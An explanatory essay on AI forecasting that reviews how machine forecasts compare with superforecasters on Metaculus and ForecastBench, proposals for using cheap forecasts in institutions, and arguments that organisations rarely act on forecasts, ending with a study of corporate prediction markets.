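# Cheap AI Forecasting at Scale for Institutional Decisions

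## What machine forecasts are and how accurate they have become

A machine forecast is a probability, or a range of values, that an AI system gives for a future event. Most of these systems run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and answer questions such as whether a government will fall by June or what petrol will cost in April. Ministries, banks and intelligence services have always needed answers to such questions, but their experts have mostly given them in words such as "likely" or "a real possibility", which nobody can mark right or wrong afterwards. Forecasting in the stricter sense means answering a precisely worded question with a number and scoring that answer once the outcome is known.

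In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions and checking them against what happened. His 2005 book reported that the experts had done barely better than random guessing, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* A later book, written with Dan Gardner, described a small group who did far better. Tetlock named them superforecasters, and the word now covers people whose tournament records place them among the most accurate forecasters. The company Good Judgment sells their forecasts, and the online forecasting platform Metaculus has its own hand-picked group, the Pros.

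These people are the benchmark for machine forecasters. In mid-2025 the machines were still clearly less accurate than they were. As of December 2026, the best machines are roughly as accurate as they are on short-term questions with clear-cut answers, and cost a few dollars or less per question.

### From a question to a score

One question in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots asked whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the registration statement with which a company starts a US stock-market listing, before 15 March 2026. A question like this needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for judging the answer later. They have to cover ambiguous cases in advance, such as whether a confidential draft counts and whose report of a filing is decisive. Even experienced question writers have to discard some questions. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 in that tournament.

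*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes what Metaculus's own simple bots do next. The program surrounding the model, called the scaffold, searches the news and gives the model a summary, the question and its rules. It instructs the model to note how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, one way the outcome could be No and one way it could be Yes, and then to give a probability. The scaffold repeats this five times, because the same model can give different numbers on different runs, and uses the median, or middle value, as the forecast. For example, if the five runs gave 3%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 15% (invented figures), the forecast would be 5%. The scaffolds of top-ranked systems search more widely and often pool several models.

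The usual way to score the result is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

- If OpenAI does not file in time, the forecast of 5% scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025.
- If OpenAI does file, it scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025.
- A forecaster who shrugs and writes 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Lower scores are better, but a score means little unless it is averaged over many questions. Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance can expect an average score of 0.0475 by writing 5%. Writing 0% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.05, and writing 20% to look cautious raises it to 0.07. If the true chance is 5%, no forecaster can do better than 0.0475 on average.

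Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which events happen. About one in twenty of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 5% likely will occur. Buyers of forecasts need calibration, but they also need forecasts that separate the events that will happen from those that will not. In the spring tournament, a third of the yes-or-no questions ended in Yes, so a bot that answered 33% to every one would have had near-perfect calibration without giving its user any information about individual questions. Its Brier score would have been about 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time.

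Prediction markets are another way to get a probability. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents can be read as a chance of about 36%. It is hard to forecast more accurately than these prices, because anyone with a better estimate can make money by trading until the price is corrected. However, markets exist only for questions that enough people want to bet on.

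### Machines against the Metaculus Pros

The best test so far comes from Metaculus' *FutureEval* programme, which runs seasonal tournaments for bots and has the Pros answer some of the same questions. The organisers form a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones cannot get a bot selected. They compare the team's combined forecast with that of ten Pros. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 of the same scored questions. The Pros had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and could argue in the comments. The bots could not see what the Pros had written.

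The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score favours the Pros. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
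|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no steady progress over the first four seasons, then nearly closed the gap within a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest season, which means that if the two teams were exactly equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance.

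The 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have a modest lead. Wilson reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with numeric answers and behind on the rest, though the samples are too small to draw conclusions from.

The variation in accuracy among machines matters to users as much as the headline result. According to Wilson, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four of ten still did in summer. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros, roughly the level of the best machines in 2024. Only a handful of systems therefore forecast as well as experts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models lag those systems by about six months and expects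 them to match top humans by the end of the year.

The Metaculus Cup has drawn more headlines but deserves a little less weight. It is an open contest, held once a season, in which people and bots compete on some fifty or sixty questions. A bot first reached the top ten in summer 2025, when the startup Mantic's system came eighth of 549, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and an AI from another startup, Preseen, came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI won for the first time in the summer 2026 Cup. Late in that contest, bots held five of the top ten places.

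That last count comes from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. He has changed his mind but still likens the Cup to an exhibition match. With sixty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings, and most entrants are amateurs who answer only some of the questions. The Metaculus synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much this can inflate a machine's rank. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle of that group.

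### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The other main benchmark is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. It continually adds questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers in its training data. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and conflict records. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

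*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index used for these scores as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50, because the Brier score is then 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. The published scores also adjust for how hard each entrant's questions were.

Harford reports that by autumn 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and untuned language models a little above 61. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097, which a forecaster would get by putting 68.9% on the right answer every time. Harford remarks that the ordinary people and untuned models are much closer to the chimps than to perfection.

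In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also passed that test, but by smaller margins. Cassi's system was the first machine to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considered this important because market questions more often concern one-off events, for which past frequencies are less helpful.

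Machine forecasting improved quickly. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, written when GPT-4.5 was still the best model on the leaderboard, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found superforecasters modestly ahead. They also quoted two guesses about when machines would catch up. The economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one or two years was much closer than the statistician Nate Silver's guess of 10 to 15.

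Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the matter, disputes the finding, and some of its objections are good. Its article *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single round in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in their paid work they discuss and revise them, and experiments show that teams forecast better than individuals. The article also criticizes the choice of questions. The market questions include whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is very different from what a foreign ministry wants to know.

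The institute had conceded part of this criticism in its announcement. It warned that the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time and that the result fits parity better than a machine lead. It also said a new superforecaster round would follow in autumn 2026. Metaculus's contests provide stronger evidence against the criticism, because their human baseline is new each season and the Pros can talk to each other. In July, Good Judgment cited these contests as ones the Pros had always won "by a large margin". The spring result, which Metaculus published in September, ended that run. The complaint about question choice still stands, because Metaculus's questions are also short-term.

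### The price in the prompt

A model could also score well on ForecastBench's market questions by simply repeating the market price, because the benchmark shows every entrant the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that simply copying the market price would have scored 70.93 on the market half of the index as of 11 August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Dominus also tested 527 entries against the price they had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number that would beat it by luck in so many tests.

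Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Tested individually, both beat the market price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that individual tests are fair here because other people had named these two as the contenders before the analysis began. That seems reasonable, and on that reading the best machine probably adds something to the market price, about as much as superforecasters do, who also saw the price. For most entries, a user with access to a market price would have done better to use the price instead.

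Another of Dominus's results matters more for institutions, because most of their questions have no market. On the same set of market questions, ForecastBench's own plain models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, barely above the score for answering 50% to every question. These models lack the search tools of specialised systems, so the 51.5 does not apply to a good scaffold. Still, the gap makes a ranking on market questions weak evidence of accuracy on questions without a market. The Metaculus contests are better evidence for those, though a bot that searches the web may still find a market on the same event.

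Good Judgment recounts that the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90%. This comparison covers one system and one kind of decision, and the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, but it shows what a forecast anchored to the market looks like.

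Dominus also found that changes in the index over time can be misleading. The superforecasters' published market score fell by 4.7 points in four months because the pool of questions had become harder, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. It is therefore safer to compare forecasters on the same date than to compare scores from different dates.

Both yardsticks have mainly tested short-range forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* observed in April 2026 that the questions resolved so far leaned towards the shortest horizons, and the spring Metaculus questions all closed within about five months. Parity holds for that kind of question. Alexander, who is enthusiastic about machine forecasters, says the next task is to find out how their accuracy declines on other kinds, starting with what-if questions, for which there is much less evidence.

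### Whether there is a ceiling

Researchers disagree about how much more accurate machine forecasts can become. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of humans using simple automated tools. They argue that more skill can reduce a forecaster's own mistakes but not the uncertainty in the event itself. For example, a forecaster who knows that an event has exactly a 5% chance of happening will still have an average squared error of 0.0475. If good human teams are already close to the minimum possible error, a machine can match them but has little room to do better.

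Parity with the Pros doesn't show whether machines have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, because machines that were still improving would also match the Pros as they passed human level. The flat result between spring and summer 2026 is consistent with a limit, but two seasons are very little evidence. Settling the question would take a clear and lasting machine lead over a team of strong human forecasters on geopolitical questions, or the clear absence of one.

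With 99 questions, the spring interval reached 3.6 points either side of the average. Narrowing it to one point either side would take about 1,300 questions at the same spread, or about thirteen seasons of the present size. A small machine lead could therefore go undetected in these contests for years. De Neufville also says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so a contest between machines and "humans with simple tools" partly compares machines with each other.

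There is some reason to doubt that the floor is close. How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on what a forecaster can find out, and machines can find out more. De Neufville describes Preseen's system answering one Cup question by reading Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's electoral board, and says that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He also thinks the systems have room to improve. Some of their faults, such as being unable to read some web pages, should be fairly easy to fix. He expects others, such as occasional overconfidence, to be harder, though probably not insurmountable.

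Prediction markets still leave room for more accurate forecasts. On the eve of the November 2026 US midterms, superforecasters' probabilities for 16 Senate races earned a better Brier score than prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market, at 0.086 against 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). The calculation assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still uncalled, and a Republican win there would have widened the gap. Races on the same night tend to swing together, so this is closer to one observation than to sixteen. It also compares humans with a market, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns whether machines will clearly outperform humans, which neither Metaculus nor ForecastBench has recorded yet.

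## The case for forecasts on every question an institution faces

The optimists' case requires AI only to match the best human forecasters, not beat them, because hardly any institution consults those people. The hope that forecasts could improve institutions' decisions predates language models. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?*, the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars stated in 2007 that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". But few people will bet on whether a regional hospital will open its new wing on time, whereas an AI can make a forecast whenever someone asks for one.

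Abundant forecasts improve decisions only if they are cheap, accurate and relevant to a choice somebody faces, and if that person believes them and acts on them. There is good evidence that AI forecasts are cheap, and that they are accurate on short-term questions with clear-cut answers. Optimists mostly assume that this accuracy carries over to longer-range and vaguer questions, that institutions will know what to ask, and that the people in charge will believe the answers and change their decisions.

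### From a rare commission to an everyday query

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he thinks bots would make a difference even if they only equaled top human forecasters, because human superforecasters are so hard to consult. A client has to find them through a specialist company, agree with them on exactly what the question means and wait weeks for the research. Someone then has to persuade the board or the minister to take the forecast seriously, which may mean explaining Tetlock's work from scratch. Few institutions bother, and those that do ask only a few very important questions.

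Alexander tried the alternative on a new project by some Silicon Valley philanthropists to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked FutureSearch, a company that sells machine forecasts, how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. For $8, he got an answer of 7% in five minutes, with 212 sources. The explanation cited the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, a development schedule that left little time for trials and mass adoption, and the likelihood that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the ambiguous wording.

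The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can check the answer before 2040, and perhaps not even then, because according to the explanation, the US does not routinely count colds. AI makes forecasts like this practical for more people. A donor considering a grant to the project could get this one within minutes, but would never have hired a team of superforecasters to produce it.

Alexander also expects people to accept machine forecasts more easily than human ones. Many object that a human pundit's "11%" is falsely precise, but they are used to computers giving such numbers in science fiction. A named product can also build a reputation that all its users recognize, because everyone can consult and cite the same AI, while only a few clients can hire Nate Silver.

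He adds that a machine has no stake in how a question is worded. Traders in prediction markets profit from gaps between the written rules and their common-sense meaning, so anyone relying on the price has to read the resolution criteria as carefully as a contract. Users can ask a machine to forecast what they actually mean, even if nobody could score the answer afterwards. But answers that nobody can score add nothing to the track record that should justify trust in the product.

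An AI forecaster can be biased even if it has no money at stake. Alexander worries that companies or governments might bias their systems' forecasts, deliberately or through the training data. He proposes letting the AIs bet against one another. Users could then favour the system that wins money from the others, or use the market price so that they don't depend on any single company.

### Sharing the research instead of competing

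Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, calls a market of AI traders a very inefficient way to produce the best forecast. In a 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he points out that people research a bet only if they might profit from it, whereas an AI does the research when asked. His co-founder Lawrence Phillips had used that difference as the basis for a public forecasting proposal earlier that year.

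Phillips objects that contests waste labour and hide reasoning. Fifty people forecasting the same event will read many of the same articles, and none of them earns points for explaining the result. Contests also have to stick to questions that someone can score. He thinks the most valuable questions require something closer to a research project, whereas a typical public forecast takes at most a few hours.

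In his design, a coordinating system splits a hard question into research tasks, assigns them to different AI agents and shifts effort towards the most promising tasks. The agents store what they have checked in a knowledge graph that links every conclusion to its supporting findings and sources. Later questions can reuse those findings. For example, research into how quickly insurers withdraw cover from a threatened shipping lane could inform forecasts about oil prices, food aid and naval deployments.

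Some agents would still argue against the conclusions, since a claim that survives a determined critic is more credible. Phillips would use part of the computing budget to convince readers, for example by showing where the system looked for contrary evidence and found none. He would also have agents scan public debates for disputed claims about the future and contribute forecasts to those debates. He wants grants to fund the work and the code to be open, so that no customer's interests shape the results.

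Lab leaders and officials could instead use private tools to examine their own decisions. Phillips supports that work but gives several reasons for a public system as well:

- A private product has to win users and may fail to, while published forecasts can reach people through the chatbots they already consult.
- People seldom go looking for evidence against a strategy on which they have staked their reputation. Publication makes it harder for them to avoid.
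- Public forecasts can change the wider discussion, including private conversations and decisions that no product would reach.

These are good reasons when the question is of general interest. They are weaker when the institution's question is secret, as when a central bank is considering an emergency measure, or when its best evidence is in confidential files.

The design also depends on answers improving with more research. Schwarz says this became possible for broad research tasks only around the start of 2026, and that before then extra computation tended to produce nonsense. FutureSearch is now building a shared store of forecasts into its commercial product, and he calls the results so far preliminary. In Phillips's own small trial, AI agents could do much of the work but were unreliable.

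Shared findings can spread mistakes. After a US export control cut off access to Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, Schwarz built a forecast of its return from 33 smaller forecasts. Nearly all of them relied on the assumption that Americans would regain access before foreigners did, but everyone regained it at the same time. Schwarz says that a single miss proves little, though he suspects that one faulty assumption ran through all his scenarios. In a knowledge graph that thousands of people use, a similar error could affect thousands of decisions.

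### Tools for people with a decision to make

Forethought is a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. Its *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools that would make this kind of analysis part of ordinary work.

"Ambient superforecasting" would feel like using a search engine. The user types a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, and the system turns it into several precise ones, perhaps asking the user which matter. For each, a model tuned for forecasting looks up how similar cases turned out, searches for other evidence, possibly including the user's own files, and produces a probability or a range. The user then sees a short summary, which explains how the precise questions differ from the original and may include a warning about a weak track record in the area.

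AI forecasting would mainly change decisions that now get no forecast, such as which completion date a department writes into its budget. Forethought argues that even a system well below superforecaster level could help there, because the alternative is intuition or punditry. It also warns that past frequencies are least helpful on some of the most important questions, and that language models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything they have handled before.

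"Scenario planning on tap" would help institutions choose between courses of action. A ministry could describe a dispute and a proposed set of sanctions, settle some details and have the program simulate what happens next hundreds of times. In each run, language models would play the main actors, and a "game master" model would judge what their moves lead to. The ministry would see how often each outcome occurred, which events were turning points and where a small change could change the result. It could then run a second set of sanctions and compare the results before announcing either.

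A crisis that follows in 300 of 1,000 runs has a 30% chance in the simulation, but 30% is a good forecast only if the game master's judgements resemble the way the world works. Forethought acknowledges that bias in those judgements would affect everything that follows, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. It suggests testing the method on historical situations, using models whose training data stop before the outcome.

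A reader with experience of scenario planning raised a different objection in reply to *AI tools for strategic awareness*, Forethought's summary of the proposals. The reader thought that much of the benefit comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future, and that they may lose the skill of imagining other options if software generates four finished ones for them. An institution could keep the meeting and use the software to prepare for it, but it would then save less of the staff time that makes these exercises expensive.

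The remaining tool would automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information such as company filings and past statements. A user who clicks on a reported action or claim would get about a page on the likely motives behind it and what it implies about undisclosed facts. The software would compare each news story with a database of facts and earlier hypotheses about the people and organisations involved. A trade negotiator might use the result to decide whether to believe the other side's explanation for a delay. However, plausible explanations are easy to generate, and public information may not reveal which one is true. If the tool were widely used, organisations would also have more reason to disclose information selectively.

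### Forecasts built into official procedures

Forethought's tools leave the decision to whoever reads the output. In *A Predictive Revolution?*, a talk at the forecasting conference Manifest, Morrison (2024) proposed making forecasts part of the decision procedure. The evidence available then included an automated system that was still less accurate than a human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.179 against 0.149. He expected good forecasts to become "too cheap to meter" soon and asked what governments could do with them.

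His most radical example is drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration would train a language model on its internal records of clinical trials and drug applications. Its reviewers would see a prediction of each new drug's safety and efficacy, and the agency would approve the drug if the prediction passed set thresholds. The agency would then use results from patients to check the prediction and improve the model. But those results would come only from approved drugs, so if a poor prediction led the agency to reject a good drug, it would not find out.

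Morrison suggests a similar method for research on human subjects. Researchers would predict what an intervention will do, carry it out, compare the result with the prediction and repeat. A funder or review board could use the model to pick the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty most. He sees the method as an alternative to randomised trials mainly where the intervention is probably valuable and a trial would be expensive. He concedes that it is poor at ruling out placebo effects, a serious limitation in medicine.

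He would run some public spending the same way. A government would choose a goal that saves it money, such as more kidney transplants or less reoffending, and use a fund to pay for the programmes that the model predicts will achieve it. It would then measure the results, update the model and refill the fund from the savings. Suppose, for illustration, that a £10 million programme appears to save £15 million. The fund grows by £5 million, but if reoffending was falling anyway, the programme didn't cause all of those savings.

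Morrison says that automation would take politics out of such decisions. It could limit interference in individual cases, but someone would still have to make the political choices of what goal to pursue and how safe a drug must be. Morrison also worries that reliable predictions of human behaviour could make coercion easier. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes a comparable trigger for AI companies. Regulators would step in when machine forecasts of dangerous events rose too high.

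### Unasked questions and unwelcome answers

An institution can benefit from these systems only if its staff know what to ask. In late 2023 Schwarz showed an early forecaster to dozens of people, including middle and senior managers. In an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he said he was shocked by how few could think of anything to forecast, although they spent their days making decisions that depended on what they expected to happen. The system was not very accurate, which may have reduced their interest. But Schwarz says that even he has to work to identify which decisions he is making and what measurable outcome would show that he chose well.

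Optimists can argue that low prices partly make up for how rarely forecasts change decisions. If one forecast in eight changed a decision, running 8,000 forecasts instead of eight would change 1,000 decisions instead of one. This argument is weaker if the most important decisions are also the hardest to change, which seems likely because leaders have the most invested in them.

Alexander shares that doubt. Governments already adopt policies that no expert who has honestly considered the matter supports, and he asks why adding a machine expert should make a difference. He also sees intelligent people post claims online that a chatbot could quickly refute. In his more hopeful scenario, a run of good calls over many years might persuade people to rely on machine judgement.

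Alexander's own behaviour gave him further reason for doubt. He asked two systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His movement had invested heavily in this cause. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside the systems' competence and carried on, though he admitted that this looked bad.

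He had a case, because AI specialists have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. A 1% or 2% chance of success can also justify a large effort if success would matter enough. But any official with a favourite project could make the same arguments when a forecast is unwelcome.

Schwarz once predicted that visible, heavily traded prediction markets on major issues would lead to better government decisions. The markets now exist, and he sees no sign of better decisions, though he allows that habits may need more time to change.

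Greater accuracy would not solve this problem. In a follow-up essay, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander makes rough guesses at how far AI could surpass people at forecasting, using analogies such as the lead that chess computers have over grandmasters. He estimates that if a market gives a 50% chance to something that will happen, the best possible AI would give it 54% to 62%. He would welcome that improvement, but expects a much larger gain from decision-makers listening to forecasts at all.

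## The case that forecasts fail for want of use, not supply

Good forecasts were available long before AI made them cheap, but few institutions used them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) described a very large geopolitical tournament that tested whether people can learn to judge future events better. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) presented the lessons to managers in the Harvard Business Review and argued that even a small improvement could give a company an edge. As early as 2004, the journalist James Surowiecki wrote in his book *The Wisdom of Crowds* that the most mystifying thing about prediction markets was corporate America's lack of interest in them. The book chapter *When No One Wants to Know* opens with this remark.

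Sceptics argue that a shortage of forecasts was never the problem, so cheaper ones will change little. A former spending policy lead at the UK Treasury makes this complaint in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*. Funders have put tens of millions of dollars into forecasting platforms and reports, and kept paying after the British government and US intelligence closed their internal prediction markets. The author has asked dozens of policy officials about the reports. Most laughed and said they had no time for them, and some asked what the platforms were.

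### Why good forecasts go unread

Forecasts may go unused partly because they threaten people's status. A chief executive who rose by sounding confident has little to gain from a public record of how often that confidence was misplaced. In *Fail Faster*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, argues that project bosses oppose markets on their own projects because the prices would show when a project was likely to fail. He hopes such warnings will one day be as standard as cost accounting, which bosses find hard to suppress.

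Leaders may also doubt that a good average record means much for a single high-stakes choice. A superforecaster's reputation rests on hundreds of questions, but a board decides only once whether to close a factory. If an event given a 20% chance happens, the board can't tell whether the forecaster was wrong or unlucky. Leaders' caution is partly reasonable, since skill at predicting elections may not extend to forecasts about factories. But the usual alternative is the board's own judgement, which often has no track record.

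Another difficulty is that most forecasts estimate whether something will happen, while the institution needs to decide what to do. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report for the lending company Upstart, point out that information is worth only as much as it improves decisions. Suppose a firm can pay £1 million for a back-up supplier, which would save it £10 million if its main supplier failed. The back-up is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 10%. If the managers already believe the chance is 30%, an accurate forecast of 20% is worth nothing, because they will buy the back-up anyway. An accurate forecast of 5% would stop the purchase and save the firm £500,000 on average, because it would avoid the £1 million price and take on an expected loss of £500,000 (5% of £10 million).

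Many forecasts don't change decisions. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of a late project, where managers might take the same steps to catch up whatever the forecast was. They also suggest that large companies have less freedom to choose than outsiders imagine. Managers often know what they should do but lack the support to do it.

### The trouble with internal tournaments

Michael Story spent years on the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that discovered superforecasters. He thinks his colleagues are too quick to blame bureaucracy and ignorance. Leaders keen on forecasting often ask him about running a tournament or market among their own staff. He nearly always advises against it, for reasons he gives in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations*.

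His main objection is that a tournament needs players, and players want simple questions with unambiguous rules. They will forecast whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date, but the organisation wants to know how worried it should be about North Korea and what to do. The more the organisers adapt their questions to the players, the less useful the answers become. Somebody also has to suspect a problem before writing a question about it, so a tournament can't reveal a danger that nobody has considered.

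Story puts the cost at six figures or more, including the time needed to write and check questions. Most employees also don't enjoy forecasting. A firm with 100,000 staff can rely on its hundred keenest employees, but a smaller firm may struggle to find enough keen people.

He does think tournaments are good at identifying skilled forecasters, and at discouraging bluster on subjects where people have strong reasons to mislead. During the pandemic, superforecasters he knew were right early about masks, airborne transmission and the arrival of vaccines. But most of their useful insights appeared on Twitter, in private briefings and in group chats rather than in their official forecasts. So at his own organisation, the Swift Centre, he asks a panel of good forecasters to split one large topic into smaller questions and explain their thinking in writing. He is promoting an alternative, and he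 offers experience rather than a controlled comparison, but that experience includes one of the most successful forecasting projects.

### Deciding what matters

A deeper version of this argument starts from the fact that every decision already contains predictions. A retailer that opens a shop in Leeds is predicting that people there will buy its goods, even if nobody says so. Before anyone can put a probability on such a belief, they have to pick it out from countless other things that might matter. They can't examine every possibility, so they rely on their goals, experience and position, and revise their view of what is relevant as circumstances change.

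Forecasting begins after somebody has set a question. It is a good way to test that question, but does little to show whether it was the right one to ask. The US Air Force pilot John Boyd divided decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and thought orienting mattered most. By this argument, a forecast that arrives at the deciding stage is usually too late to change how people see the situation.

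The financial columnist Matt Levine gives the example of the bidding war for Warner, when people could bet on which company would win. A large shareholder such as BlackRock had less use for the resulting probability than for understanding how each outcome would affect the share price, the industry and the shareholder's other investments. BlackRock's chief investment strategist has likewise dismissed single-number forecasts for long-term strategy and prefers scenarios.

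The proposed remedy is a "living thesis", a model of the situation that decision-makers build themselves and keep revising. Suppose a bus company is considering electric buses:

1. Its managers map the factors that matter, such as power prices, battery deliveries and the date of the depot's grid connection, and how they affect one another. Conditional trees, a method for finding the most informative forecasting questions, could help here.
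2. The map might show that everything depends on the grid connection, which the managers had treated as a detail. That suggests an action, such as paying for a temporary supply.
3. Forecasts then test the action by estimating how likely the buses are to run on time with the temporary supply and without it.

AI agents would watch for news that made the map outdated, such as a ruling by the energy regulator. The managers would decide whether to change the map, so they would have to keep thinking about it. Forecasts would work in the background, much as market data feeds the Bloomberg terminals that financial traders use.

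Two prototypes cover parts of this. Metaculus announced Radiant in February 2026, a whiteboard-like tool for linking forecasts to show how they interact. Users could not add their own plan and see how it would fare. Deep Future uses AI agents to map a strategic situation and look for actions that might influence it, but early on it had only a waiting list.

Nobody has yet shown that people who build a living thesis make better decisions. Practitioners of foresight, the older craft of preparing for the future through scenarios and trends, find that people act more readily on models they helped to build. That may be because they learned something from the model, or because it reflects what they already believed. Managers who choose a model's factors can leave out the awkward ones. The argument also treats judging what matters and forecasting it as more separate than they are. Story's friends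 did both during the pandemic, once they were free to write about whatever they thought important.

Harford argues that people lose much of the benefit of forecasting if software does it for them, the same objection that Forethought's reader raised about scenario planning. In the same way, someone who has a language model write an essay may get an excellent one but misses the thinking that comes with drafting it. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, a benefit that someone who only reads a machine's answer would miss. This is a good reason not to replace such exercises with machine forecasts, but many organisations never hold them and so would lose none of these benefits.

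### Prediction markets inside companies

Companies provide the best test of whether people use accurate forecasts once they have them. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied three of the largest internal prediction markets they knew of, including one at Google that Cowgill had helped create.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
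| Main subjects | Company targets | Car sales and new features | Economy, prices and politics |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | 58 hand-picked staff |
| Active traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Rewards | $10,000 in raffle prizes per quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |

When Google ran a market on a number, such as how many people would use Gmail by the end of the quarter, it usually divided the possible answers into five ranges that an expert considered equally likely. Employees used play money to trade contracts on each range. Ford's sales contracts paid more if the company sold more vehicles, so their price was a sales forecast. Koch mostly used yes-or-no contracts, for example on whether an economic figure would exceed a certain level.

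The markets did well against the companies' own experts. Their average squared error was about 25% lower than the official sales forecaster's at Ford, 27% lower than that of the experts who had set the ranges at Google, and 8% to 9% lower than the experts' at Koch. The Google and Koch results were statistically significant, but the experts there were only helping to set up contracts and may not have tried very hard. Ford was a stronger test because the company planned production around its forecaster's numbers, but that comparison covered only six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, and the gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.104).

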